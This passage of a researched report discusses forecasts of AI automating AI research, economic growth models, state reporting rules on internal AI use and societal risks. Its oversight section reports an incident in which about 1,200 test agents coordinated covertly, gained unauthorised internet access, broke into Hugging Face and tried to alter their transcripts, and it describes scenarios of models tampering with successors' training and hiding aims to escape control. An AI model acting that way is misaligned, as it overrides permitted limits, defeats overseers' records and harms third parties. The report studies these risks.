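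Kokotajlo and Lifland get the figure of 250 by extending the survey answers about better researchers beyond the human range. The eight respondents attributed a factor of 3.25 to choosing experiments better. If a gap twice as large multiplies progress by the square of that, the factor is about 10.6, close to the step from 25 to 250. The figure of 2,000 comes from comparing the last step with the one before it. They argue that there is plenty of room for improvement above human ability, because they see no sign that differences between researchers matter less near the top.

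These time estimates are extremely uncertain. The 95-year estimate has an 80% interval of 2.4 years to a million years. With AI's help, the step from the best human level to the superintelligent researcher could take two weeks or 56 years.

### A slower forecast from the same group

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, replaced this forecast. The new model includes the compute needed for experiments and focuses on "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results. Once coding is automated, it matters less and less in the model, because the supply of chips limits how many experiments the company can run.

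The old forecast implied that each doubling of the acceleration factor would take about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's central case, improvements in taste alone make each doubling take 1.2 times as long as the one before. Raising the factor from 25 to 1,600 requires six doublings. Together, these would take about three times as long as the first doubling in the old forecast, and about ten times as long as the first in the new central case.

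The change comes mostly from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The group based that estimate on how fast AI systems have moved through the range of human ability on other measures. This is better than a guess, but progress on those measures may not predict progress at choosing experiments very well.

Doublings still get shorter in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as before. The model also lets the supply of chips grow, which can sustain progress when better research taste alone would not. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland estimates a 30% chance of going from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. Kokotajlo calls the model the best available, but trusts it less on the speed of this transition than on when AI will automate coding.

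### Doubts about factors in the hundreds

The factors of 250 and 2,000 have the least evidence behind them. The surveys compare median researchers with the best ones, and nobody has observed a better-than-human researcher working with the same chips. Even an AI with perfect research taste would have to test some of its ideas. If a few large experiments provide most of the useful information, choosing experiments better might add very little.

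Speedups this large also leave almost no time for each round of improvement. At 250 times the usual pace, a year's worth of software progress takes 35 hours, and at 2,000 times it takes less than four and a half hours. If building and testing an improved system took a week, each new system at the 250-fold pace would have to deliver almost five years' worth of progress. A speedup in the hundreds would probably require AI systems to improve continuously while they work, without waiting for long training runs.

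More copies of an AI system may also run out of problems they can solve. Tadepalli describes a model by Cunningham and Shetty in which AI research is like picking apples, and an AI system can reach only up to a certain height. A thousand copies would clear the lower branches much faster than one, but picking the higher apples would require a more capable system. Davidson and Houlden instead convert gains in ability into an equivalent number of extra copies, which could hide this limit.

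Erdil and Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that a software-driven acceleration would last beyond a ten-fold improvement in algorithms. The effective compute behind leading models (their training compute, adjusted for better algorithms) has recently grown about ten-fold a year, so on their view the acceleration would end after roughly one year's worth of progress at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden expect it to last through at least several ten-fold improvements, but they are also less optimistic than *AI 2027* and give about a 20% chance to an acceleration faster than its median scenario.

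These objections apply most strongly to the largest speedups. A speedup of 5 to 25 times has at least some support from researchers, though few were asked. It is also possible even if experiments take days or weeks, provided AI can learn enough from each one.

### How far software could improve

Any acceleration has to end, because better algorithms can only reduce the computing power a task needs so far. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could become between a million (10^6) and 10^16 times as efficient after AI takes over AI research. Gains that large would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, with effective compute growing ten-fold a year.

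Davidson and Houlden begin by comparing how efficiently AI and people learn. By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. If a company needs 10^28 operations to train the first AI system that can do all AI research, people learn about 10,000 times as efficiently as that system. Davidson and Houlden allow for anything from 100 to a million times. They then list ways software could improve on human learning.

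| Improvement over human learning | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data relative to the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Higher-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| No need to obey the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
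| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first row has the widest range. The brain has around 10^14 connections but, at one piece of data a second, takes in only about 10^9 pieces in 30 years. Language models learn most efficiently with about 20 pieces of data for each parameter. If the same rule held for brains, a smaller network trained on much more data could need far less computation to match a person. But the rule comes from one kind of AI model, and brains may work differently.

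Multiplying the low ends of the table's ranges gives a gain of about 7,000 times, and multiplying the high ends gives almost 10^14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap. They call the distance to the limits a massive uncertainty, and much of the table is guesswork.

The distance to the limit affects when progress stops accelerating as well as when it stops altogether. In their model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, and software then improves more and more slowly. With the middle estimate of 11 years' worth of progress to the limit, that happens after a little under two years' worth. If r starts at 3.6, acceleration lasts almost eight years' worth.

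Returns may not decline so evenly in practice. They could stay high until software is close to the limit, or collapse early because further gains need huge experiments. Ord points out that growth that first looks explosive can be the start of an S-shaped curve. If that curve levels off high enough, a formula for explosive growth might hold only briefly and still describe an enormous rise in ability.

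Past progress is a reason to doubt the larger estimates of the distance to the limits. The fastest sustained gain that Davidson and Houlden found in Epoch AI's data was a 100-fold rise over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2. Even their lowest estimate requires a gain 10,000 times as large, without any new chips.

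## What would a world with ten times faster AI progress look like?

At ten times today's pace, AI would make a year's worth of progress about every five weeks, while factories, laws and people changed at their usual speed. Most people might notice little in the first few months. Coding and mathematics would probably change first, and hospitals and building sites much later. The leading AI companies would have far better systems than anyone else, and many of their legally required reports would describe systems they had already replaced.

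### A year in five weeks

In 2023, AI systems could complete only research tasks that take a person seconds. The best systems now complete tasks that take experts hours to days, according to Chan and colleagues. At ten times the pace, an advance of that size would take about four months. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and a comparable change would take 18 days at the faster pace.

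A four-week safety test would span about forty weeks of progress at today's pace. By the time testers approved a model, its developer could have a successor as far ahead of it as today's models are ahead of those from nine months ago. The developer could wait for each test and lose much of the speedup, or start using the successor before anyone had finished testing it. AI could shorten tests that a computer can grade. It would help less with trials with people, such as those that measure whether a model helps volunteers plan dangerous biology experiments, because the volunteers would still read and think at human speed.

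Customers would fall behind too. If a hospital took six months to approve and install an AI system, that system would trail the newest ones by as much progress as now takes five years, though it might still be far better than anything on sale today.

The gaps between developers could also grow. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. Suppose a leading company reaches the ten-fold pace and a rival gets there four months later. In those four months the leader makes forty months' worth of progress at the old pace, while the rival only reaches the point where the leader began, so the gap grows from four months' worth of progress to forty. If the rival could copy the leader's methods immediately and speed up at the same time, the gap would stay at four months' worth of progress, which takes about 12 days at the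 ten-fold pace.

A ten-fold pace might not last long. If software has room for another 6 to 16 years' worth of progress, as Davidson and Houlden estimate, AI would use that up in 7 to 19 months at that pace. Progress could then slow unless more chips kept it going.

Outsiders might not notice the change at first. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares the public to someone at the roadside who sees one sports car pass at 200 miles per hour and another, a few minutes later, at 300. The difference is huge to the people in the cars, but the bystander sees two very fast cars. Most people already can't keep up with new AI models, so commentators might conclude that automated research was one more empty promise. The bystander would notice if the second car flew, and the public would likewise notice if AI began to do something of a completely different kind.

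### Narrow and broad progress

Much of the economy could stay the same even if AI research went ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the rest of the economy. AI needs only narrow capabilities to speed up its own development. For example, a system that is excellent at making training code run faster can speed up AI research without being any better at managing a warehouse.

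The effect on the rest of the economy depends on what they call passthrough, the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%:

growth of broad capabilities = passthrough × growth of algorithmic efficiency

If algorithms improve ten times as fast but passthrough falls to a tenth of its old value, broad capabilities improve no faster than before. For broad capabilities to keep accelerating, the following must hold:

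strength of the narrow feedback + change in passthrough > 1

The first term is the percentage by which the rate of new algorithmic discoveries rises when efficiency rises by 1%. The second is the percentage by which passthrough changes with the same 1% rise. Suppose, for example, that the first is 1.3 and the second is −0.4, so their sum is 0.9. Once algorithms are a hundred times as efficient, they improve four times as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities improve at only 63% of their original rate.

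Passthrough could fall because some kinds of work offer too little data to learn from. Attempts at calming a frightened patient, for example, can't be checked by the million the way a computer can check attempts at a proof. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think we might see solutions to long-standing mathematical puzzles and breakthroughs in computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields. A mathematician's job could change within weeks even if the only change a plumber noticed was some better apps.

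Chan and colleagues take more seriously the possibility of a wider change, in which AI systems could quickly overtake human experts in most fields and greatly speed up technology in general. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way narrow progress could spread. An AI system optimizing only for higher benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. Such algorithms would help most in fields where data are scarce.

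Experience so far suggests that faster AI progress would have narrow effects at first. AI has increased the amount of code written far more than the use of new software, and few executives report any effect on their firms. But these data reflect how quickly firms adopt AI as well as what it can do, and a system that could learn a firm's procedures in an afternoon would be much easier to adopt than today's systems. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it became superhuman at everything else. They add that even a system that was superhuman at everything might have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators.

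### Systems that only the company sees

AI companies use their best models before they release them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If progress were ten times faster, six weeks would bring as much of it as almost fourteen months do now, and six months would bring as much as five years do.

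The delay could get longer as research speeds up. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may hesitate to release a model that speeds up AI research, because competitors could use it too. Companies may also hold models back for safety. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to a few cybersecurity partners, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

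Internal models can also be more dangerous than equally capable public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. A company may also let its internal models read private code, change experiments and start training runs.

These models can change without anything that looks like a launch. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February adjusting it daily and connecting it to new tools. By March its abilities may be very different, although no single change seemed important enough to report.

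### What companies have to report

California and New York have the most explicit rules on internal use, and their provisions are nearly identical. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties fall on large developers, which New York defines as those that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations.

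These companies must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear exactly when ordinary development becomes use that the law covers.

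Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the companies must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use. The California bill originally required companies to publish these risk assessments, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The summaries don't have to include the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in either law that would let officials check them independently. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it comes in.

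If AI progressed ten times faster, more would change before each reporting deadline. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that summaries are due to New York within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If a risk arose on the first day of a quarter, the state might not learn of it for four months, during which AI would make more than three years' worth of progress at today's pace.

| Duty | Time allowed | Progress in that time at ten times the pace |
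|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident in New York | 72 hours | 1 month's worth |
| Report a critical safety incident in California | 15 days | 5 months' worth |
| Send New York a quarterly summary | 30 days after the quarter ends | 10 months' worth |
| Review the published framework | 1 year | 10 years' worth |

Both states require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

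The European Union's AI Act may also cover internal models, since it applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use". Kwon and Casper think most internal models would count, though the exact boundaries are untested. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume a model is exempt because it stays in-house. But companies must give the EU a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators would mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

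American states have since gone further. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has adopted rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. New York has opened a registration portal and founded a centre that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre could do some of the checking that is now missing, depending on how much access companies give it.

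Congress has not yet passed any of the federal proposals. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a model's code and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but only if they knew the model existed. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

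A company could speed up its AI progress ten-fold without a clear legal duty to report it. Chan and colleagues find that existing rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or do not specify which figures companies must report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that there is also no standard procedure for reporting on internal models. Officials may therefore struggle to compare companies' reports.

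*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, says lawmakers face an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people unprotected. Faster progress makes both mistakes worse. If progress were ten times faster, an official who spent a year gathering evidence would end up with a study of systems as outdated as ten-year-old systems are today.

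### Less time to adapt

Chan and colleagues warn that an acceleration this large could create dangers faster than society can respond. Biology is their clearest example. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and inject one person at a time. The order of advances also matters, because a model that is good at biology might arrive before anyone has built adequate safeguards against its misuse.

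Hacking is less one-sided, because AI can speed up defence as much as attack, although people still have to install the repairs.

Workers could also find a fast change harder than a slow one, even if both ended in the same place. Cunningham and colleagues compare a fast change to the "China shock", the rapid loss of American manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports. A worker with ten years to change occupation can retrain or retire, but one with a single year may be competing with thousands of others for the same few jobs. More workers would face this if AI progress were broad. If AI advanced quickly only in mathematics and coding, the damage would be concentrated among the people who do that work.

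AI might also help society adapt. Chan and colleagues point to research in which AI helped people with different political views find common ground. Governments could use similar tools to write rules and consult the public more quickly. But people would still have to vote on the rules and enforce them, so AI would probably speed up the process much less than tenfold.

### Overseeing thousands of agents

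The people who do AI research also notice when it goes wrong. Chan and colleagues argue that as AI takes over the work, people will have fewer chances to find problems and may eventually lose the expertise to fix them. AI systems could supervise one another, but nobody knows how to make that reliable, and recent models have become harder to oversee.

A fault could also pass from one generation of AI to the next. Delaney and colleagues describe how a model with aims its developer did not intend could tamper with its successor's training data, tests or code. The effects could build up over several generations and be hard to detect. At ten times the pace, there might be many more generations between annual audits.

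An incident in July 2026 showed how oversight of a large group of agents can fail. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 internal agents, which were supposed to work separately. Chan and colleagues report that the agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board and gained unauthorised access to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions.

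This is strong evidence that a large group of agents can get past barriers meant to keep its members apart. The attempt to alter the transcripts matters because nobody can watch 1,200 agents at once, so supervisors have to rely on records. The incident is weaker evidence about agents that do ordinary research, because these agents were taking a hacking test and breaking into systems was close to what OpenAI had asked them to do. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have also reported incidents during cyber tests. Anthropic's main internal platform has about 30,000 agents, 25 times as many as took part in OpenAI's tests.

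Faster research could also improve oversight if companies used enough of their AI labour for safety work. If safety research also went ten times as fast, researchers would get as much done before each new level of capability as they do now. Anthropic's agents have already beaten human researchers on one safety problem, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Developers would also struggle to trust an AI system's safety research if they couldn't tell whether the system itself was trustworthy.

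### Power and who has it

Courts, voters, rival companies and other countries can restrain a powerful organisation only if it cannot vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them. Chan and colleagues fear that faster AI progress would let an organisation do that. A country with a small lead in military research could turn it into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare, and rivals that expected this might attack first.

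The danger could also come from within a country. People with secret access to the best models could use them to persuade key decision-makers. Over a longer period, governments could automate work that now needs the cooperation of many officials, so fewer people could stop an abuse of power by refusing to take part. Cunningham and colleagues add that rapid change could temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to take control of institutions.

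The main counter-argument is that AI capabilities spread. If open models stay only four months behind, as they are now, rivals and the public soon get most of what the leader has. But at ten times the pace, four months would bring more than three years of progress at today's rate, so capabilities would have to spread much faster than they do now to give the same protection. Chan and colleagues also note that AI could make the world more stable if it helped defenders more than attackers. A narrow acceleration would limit what the leader could do with its advantage, but hacking is one of the skills most likely to improve early.

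## What would a world with a thousand times the research effort look like?

A thousand times today's AI research effort would equal the work of up to ten million researchers, about as many as now work in all fields combined. If all of that effort moved to other sciences, it would at first only double the world's research effort. Fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take about 600 times the world's present effort, so AI labour would have to keep growing quickly. Laboratories, factories and institutions could still hold back the results. Forecasts of AI's effect by 2040 range from making the economy 4% larger to making it grow by 30% a year.

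### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe three stages, each leading to the next. AI first speeds up its own improvement. AI systems then speed up research in the other sciences, which they call a technology explosion. Finally, new technologies let factories and robots build more factories and robots, which they call an industrial explosion.

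They estimate the second link with the equation that others use for AI research, but with values for the whole economy. A now stands for productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and equipment. λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4, so ideas get harder to find much faster than they seem to in software. With these values, productivity grows by 1.25% a year when research effort grows by 4%.

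To make progress ten times as fast, effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas get harder to find ten times as fast. Over a decade, the total increase is

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

Multiplying research effort a thousand-fold would take the work of 6.2 billion researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply. They estimate that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about ten-fold a year, while the chips available for running models grow 2.5-fold, so the AI workforce could grow 25-fold a year. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses a slower trend, in which the computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles about every ten months. The table starts from ten million AI researchers.

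| Growth of AI labour | Basis | Time to reach 6.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 25-fold a year | Cheaper models and more chips | 2 years |
| 5-fold a year | MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario | 4 years |
| Doubling every ten months | More chips alone | Almost 8 years |

In the conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

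Continued growth in effort matters because the effect of a single jump fades. The same equation implies that if effort in every field rose a thousand-fold and then stayed level, a century of progress would take about three and a half years, but the rest of the decade would add only another 33 years' worth.

The equation also assumes that research takes only thought. In practice it takes both people and equipment, and labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. If the supply of equipment and physical labour stayed fixed, the required increase would rise from 620-fold to roughly 7,000-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold, which is still far below the ten-million-fold increase in their conservative scenario.

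MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion is much weaker if research cannot absorb so many workers. In a footnote, they try a formula, suggested by Trammell, in which each ten-fold increase in effort adds the same amount to the pace of progress. A ten-million-fold increase then makes progress 13 times as fast, and a thousand-fold increase makes it about six times as fast. These figures assume that ideas don't get harder to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that if they do, "the case no longer seems clear". Whether a century of progress in a decade is plausible therefore depends on how well research can be divided among many workers.

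### What intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines a similar workforce of millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects several things to hold it back. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Particle physicists already lack the data to choose between their theories. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, and nothing travels faster than light. Laws, habits and governments also change slowly.

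He expects AI to eventually find ways around many of these obstacles, for example by replacing animal experiments with better tests on cells. He guesses that biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

The guess rests on how biologists make their biggest discoveries. Amodei thinks perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei thinks these patterns suggest a shortage of talented people rather than of experiments. He has worked as a biologist, but he also runs a company that sells AI, and missed connections look more obvious in hindsight.

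Even so, he is very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to follow others. If a treatment needs three attempts and each takes a year to test, it will take three years, whether ten people work on it or ten million. The larger workforce can test thousands of other treatments in the meantime.

Clinical trials might become shorter. Amodei argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. Because ageing takes decades, drugs against it would be harder to test unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

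*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. That is a fair objection to treating them as permanent, but each one would still cause some delay until AI found a way around it.

### Factories that build factories

New designs have little effect until somebody builds them. At present, extra machines have limited use without people to run them, so industry cannot grow much faster than its workforce allows. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that robots able to do almost all skilled manual work would remove this limit. Factories could then make the parts for more factories, power stations and chips.

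They give two rough calculations of the speed. One of the best humanoid robots costs about $100,000 and could work five times the hours of an employee who earns $50,000 a year. With running costs of $25,000 a year, it would pay for itself in under six months. Construction takes longer, and if an automated factory needs two years to build another, and three-quarters of factories are doing this at any time, the number of factories grows by about 32% a year.

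The robot in the first calculation does not exist yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. People would have to build the first capable robots, so growth would start slowly. Competition between robots would also reduce the early profits. Robots could become much cheaper, too. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of total production. If humanoid robots did the same, raising production from 10,000 a year to a billion a year would cut the price from $100,000 to about $2,500.

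Permits for new plants could slow the expansion, though MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country that waived them might soon have most of the world's industry. Materials are a more distant limit. Multiplying the world's energy use by 100 with today's solar panels would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the known and estimated deposits. Engineers would have to mine poorer rock or find a substitute.

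### Automating research or automating work

Economists call growth explosive when it is far above anything in history, perhaps 20% a year or more, or when the growth rate itself keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the main economic models to find out when AI would cause explosive growth. They conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically in almost all of the models, but automating research alone might not.

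The reason is that machines and workers now depend on each other. A second digger is no use to a builder without a second driver. If machines could replace workers completely, output Y would be

Y = AK + BL

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each of them produces. A is also the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If A stays at 1 and all output goes into new machines, their number doubles every year. If research raises A as well, the machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

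Automating only research has a smaller lasting effect, because new ideas quickly get harder to find across the economy as a whole. The ratio λ/β, which must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating on its own, is about one third. Growth would rise for a while as AI researchers were added, but in the long run it would still depend on population growth. If the population grows by 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run growth from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

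Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that software alone could drive a long acceleration, likewise argue that broad automation matters more than research. An AI system that can do office work, drive lorries and build houses adds to output directly, without any new discoveries. Trammell and Korinek's results support this view for the long run. But they add that the temporary burst of research could produce the machines that automate everything else, in which case research would matter a great deal.

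The two kinds of automation also strengthen each other. If AI does all the research and part of the production, growth becomes explosive when

λ / (1 − α) > β

where α is the share of income that goes to machines and other capital. With λ/β at one third, α has to rise above two-thirds, compared with about one third today.

Natural resources would slow growth but would not necessarily prevent a large increase. They earn less than 5% of income, so capital could earn up to 95%. If productivity kept growing at 1.25% a year, Trammell and Korinek's formula would then give economic growth of about 25% a year. When capital earns one third of income, the formula gives a little under 2%.

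In some of the models they reviewed, companies have a reason to slow down. A company invests in a new product because it expects to profit before a better one appears. If better ones appeared every few weeks, the investment might not pay off. AI researchers might also need information that only real economic activity produces, such as how a new machine performs after a year of use.

### The slowest essential tasks

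*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that large gains will come late because production is a chain of tasks, and the weakest links limit total output. Computers can do enormous calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide what to calculate. Jones therefore expects growth to accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of these links.

As in AI research, the last tasks to be automated matter most. If an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, going from 90% automation to 99% raises the limit on output from 10 times its original level to 100 times. An economy could therefore change fairly slowly for years, then grow very fast as automation nears completion.

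Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model of this kind to American data. They found that machines' productivity on a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so automating a task continues to bring gains for decades. Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation.

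Jones and Tonetti nevertheless forecast modest effects. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports their result that output is 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their scenario with the fastest automation, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. The forecasts differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how soon AI can do the remaining work, and past data cannot settle which is right. Earlier machines each did a few tasks, whereas an AI system that could learn any job might remove many weak links at once.

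MacAskill and Moorhouse also measure something different from Jones. They argue that technology could advance by a century even if medicine stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and similar fields advanced enough. That may be true of knowledge, but people buy only so much of what those fields make cheaper. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives the example of farming, which fell from about 90% of the economy to 0.8% because mechanisation made food so cheap.

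### Slow adoption

People may keep doing work for years after AI could do it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy slowly. That could happen even if AI were good at research. A thousand times the research effort could give a company many good ideas, but somebody would still have to choose among them, retrain the staff, satisfy the insurers and take the blame if something went wrong.

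The slow spread of earlier technologies supports this view. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine. Electric lighting and the personal computer each took about 30 years to reach half of households. AI has also spread slowly so far, and most American firms do not yet report using it.

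AI might spread faster than electricity did, for several reasons. Most offices already have the computers they need, whereas factories had to install new wiring and motors. Companies now need specialists to set up AI systems, but Inference Magazine expects adoption to get easier as the systems learn to handle long tasks. Amodei also mentions that mobile phones spread quickly in sub-Saharan Africa, where people bought them without any government campaign.

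These points apply best to work done on a computer. Hospitals still have to build new operating theatres, and a tested drug still has to be made in a factory. Inference Magazine's own forecast, from early 2025, is that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth, probably near the lower end. With 3 extra points a year, the economy would be about a third larger after ten years than without AI. Growth would then be very fast by historical standards, but not explosive.

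Average adoption is also a poor guide to danger, because one determined user can do harm with a dangerous technology. Jones warns that weak links may speed up the harm from AI even as they slow the benefits. A chain fails if one link breaks, so a criminal with superhuman hacking skills could do great damage in an economy that had hardly begun to use AI.

### Twenty minutes to decide

To show what compressing a century into a decade would demand of governments, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Second World War takes about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

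In reality, only technology would speed up, and many institutions have fixed timetables. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

Several difficult decisions could then arise within a few years of each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect deadly pathogens to become cheaper to make and drones to shrink to the size of a beetle. They calculate that a large aircraft hangar could hold one of these drones for every person on Earth. A much larger industry could also build far bigger nuclear arsenals. Governments would also have to decide who may claim resources in space and whether some AI systems deserve rights.

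MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could solve some of these problems, but others may come before AI is good enough or trustworthy enough to help. Some solutions also work only if they are adopted in advance. For example, rivals might agree to share power while each fears losing, but the winner of a race would have little reason to sign. More ordinary preparations include stockpiling protective equipment and fitting buildings with ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs.

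### Three possible worlds

In one possible world, AI is far ahead of people, but the economy is largely familiar. AI solves famous mathematical problems every week and designs materials that nobody has yet made. New medicines still wait for trials, people still build houses, and most people's incomes grow only slightly faster than before. This could happen if a few essential tasks stay slow because experiments take time, robots remain clumsy or institutions refuse to hand over decisions. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that debates about AI focus more on jobs and output than on health. Even in this world, a better treatment for cancer could matter far more to people than its effect on GDP would suggest.

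Fast growth with broad benefits requires machines that can do nearly all work, including physical work. Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries grow by 20% a year. Over ten years, that would raise income per head in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to more than $12,000. He also thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years if governments and charities make a huge effort.

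Growth alone would not spread these benefits. In most of Trammell and Korinek's models of automated production, workers' share of income falls towards zero. Wages can still rise if people remain better than machines at some things, such as childcare or religious services, where customers may want a human. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers and land is scarce, wages fall. Broad prosperity therefore also depends on who owns the machines, or on governments that tax the owners and share the proceeds.

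In the worst of the three worlds, a small group holds nearly all the power, or no human does. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that loyal AI systems and robots could replace a dictator's soldiers and officials, and that a company with self-expanding factories might build its own army. This outcome becomes likely if a small lead in AI grows faster than rivals can catch up. Better surveillance and AI supporters that never withdraw their loyalty would then help the group stay in power.

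People could lose control altogether if AI systems had aims of their own and hid them until nobody could switch the systems off. Chan and colleagues warn that such systems might escape from their developers' computers and form networks that people could not contain. At the extreme, humanity could be marginalised or go extinct. This scenario assumes that training produces such aims and that people fail to detect them in time.

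The same level of technology could lead to good or bad outcomes. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says the powerful AI that worries him is the same AI he hopes will bring cures and growth. One world could also turn into another. An economy with 90% of its work automated might look fairly ordinary for years, then grow explosively once robots could do the rest. A group with the best AI could seize power before that growth began, because taking over a government does not require automating construction.

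## When might each level be reached, and how would outsiders know?

Several people who build or study the most capable AI systems expect AI to be able to do most or all AI research by about 2028. Research effort could grow ten-fold soon afterwards, and perhaps a thousand-fold, because the chips to run that many AI researchers may already exist. AI progress itself looks less likely to become ten times faster that early, and the best-known forecasts give no date for a doubling of the world's software output. Outsiders could detect a doubling of software output mostly from public data, but to measure research effort and the pace of progress, they would need figures that AI companies mostly keep private.

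### What forecasters have put a date on

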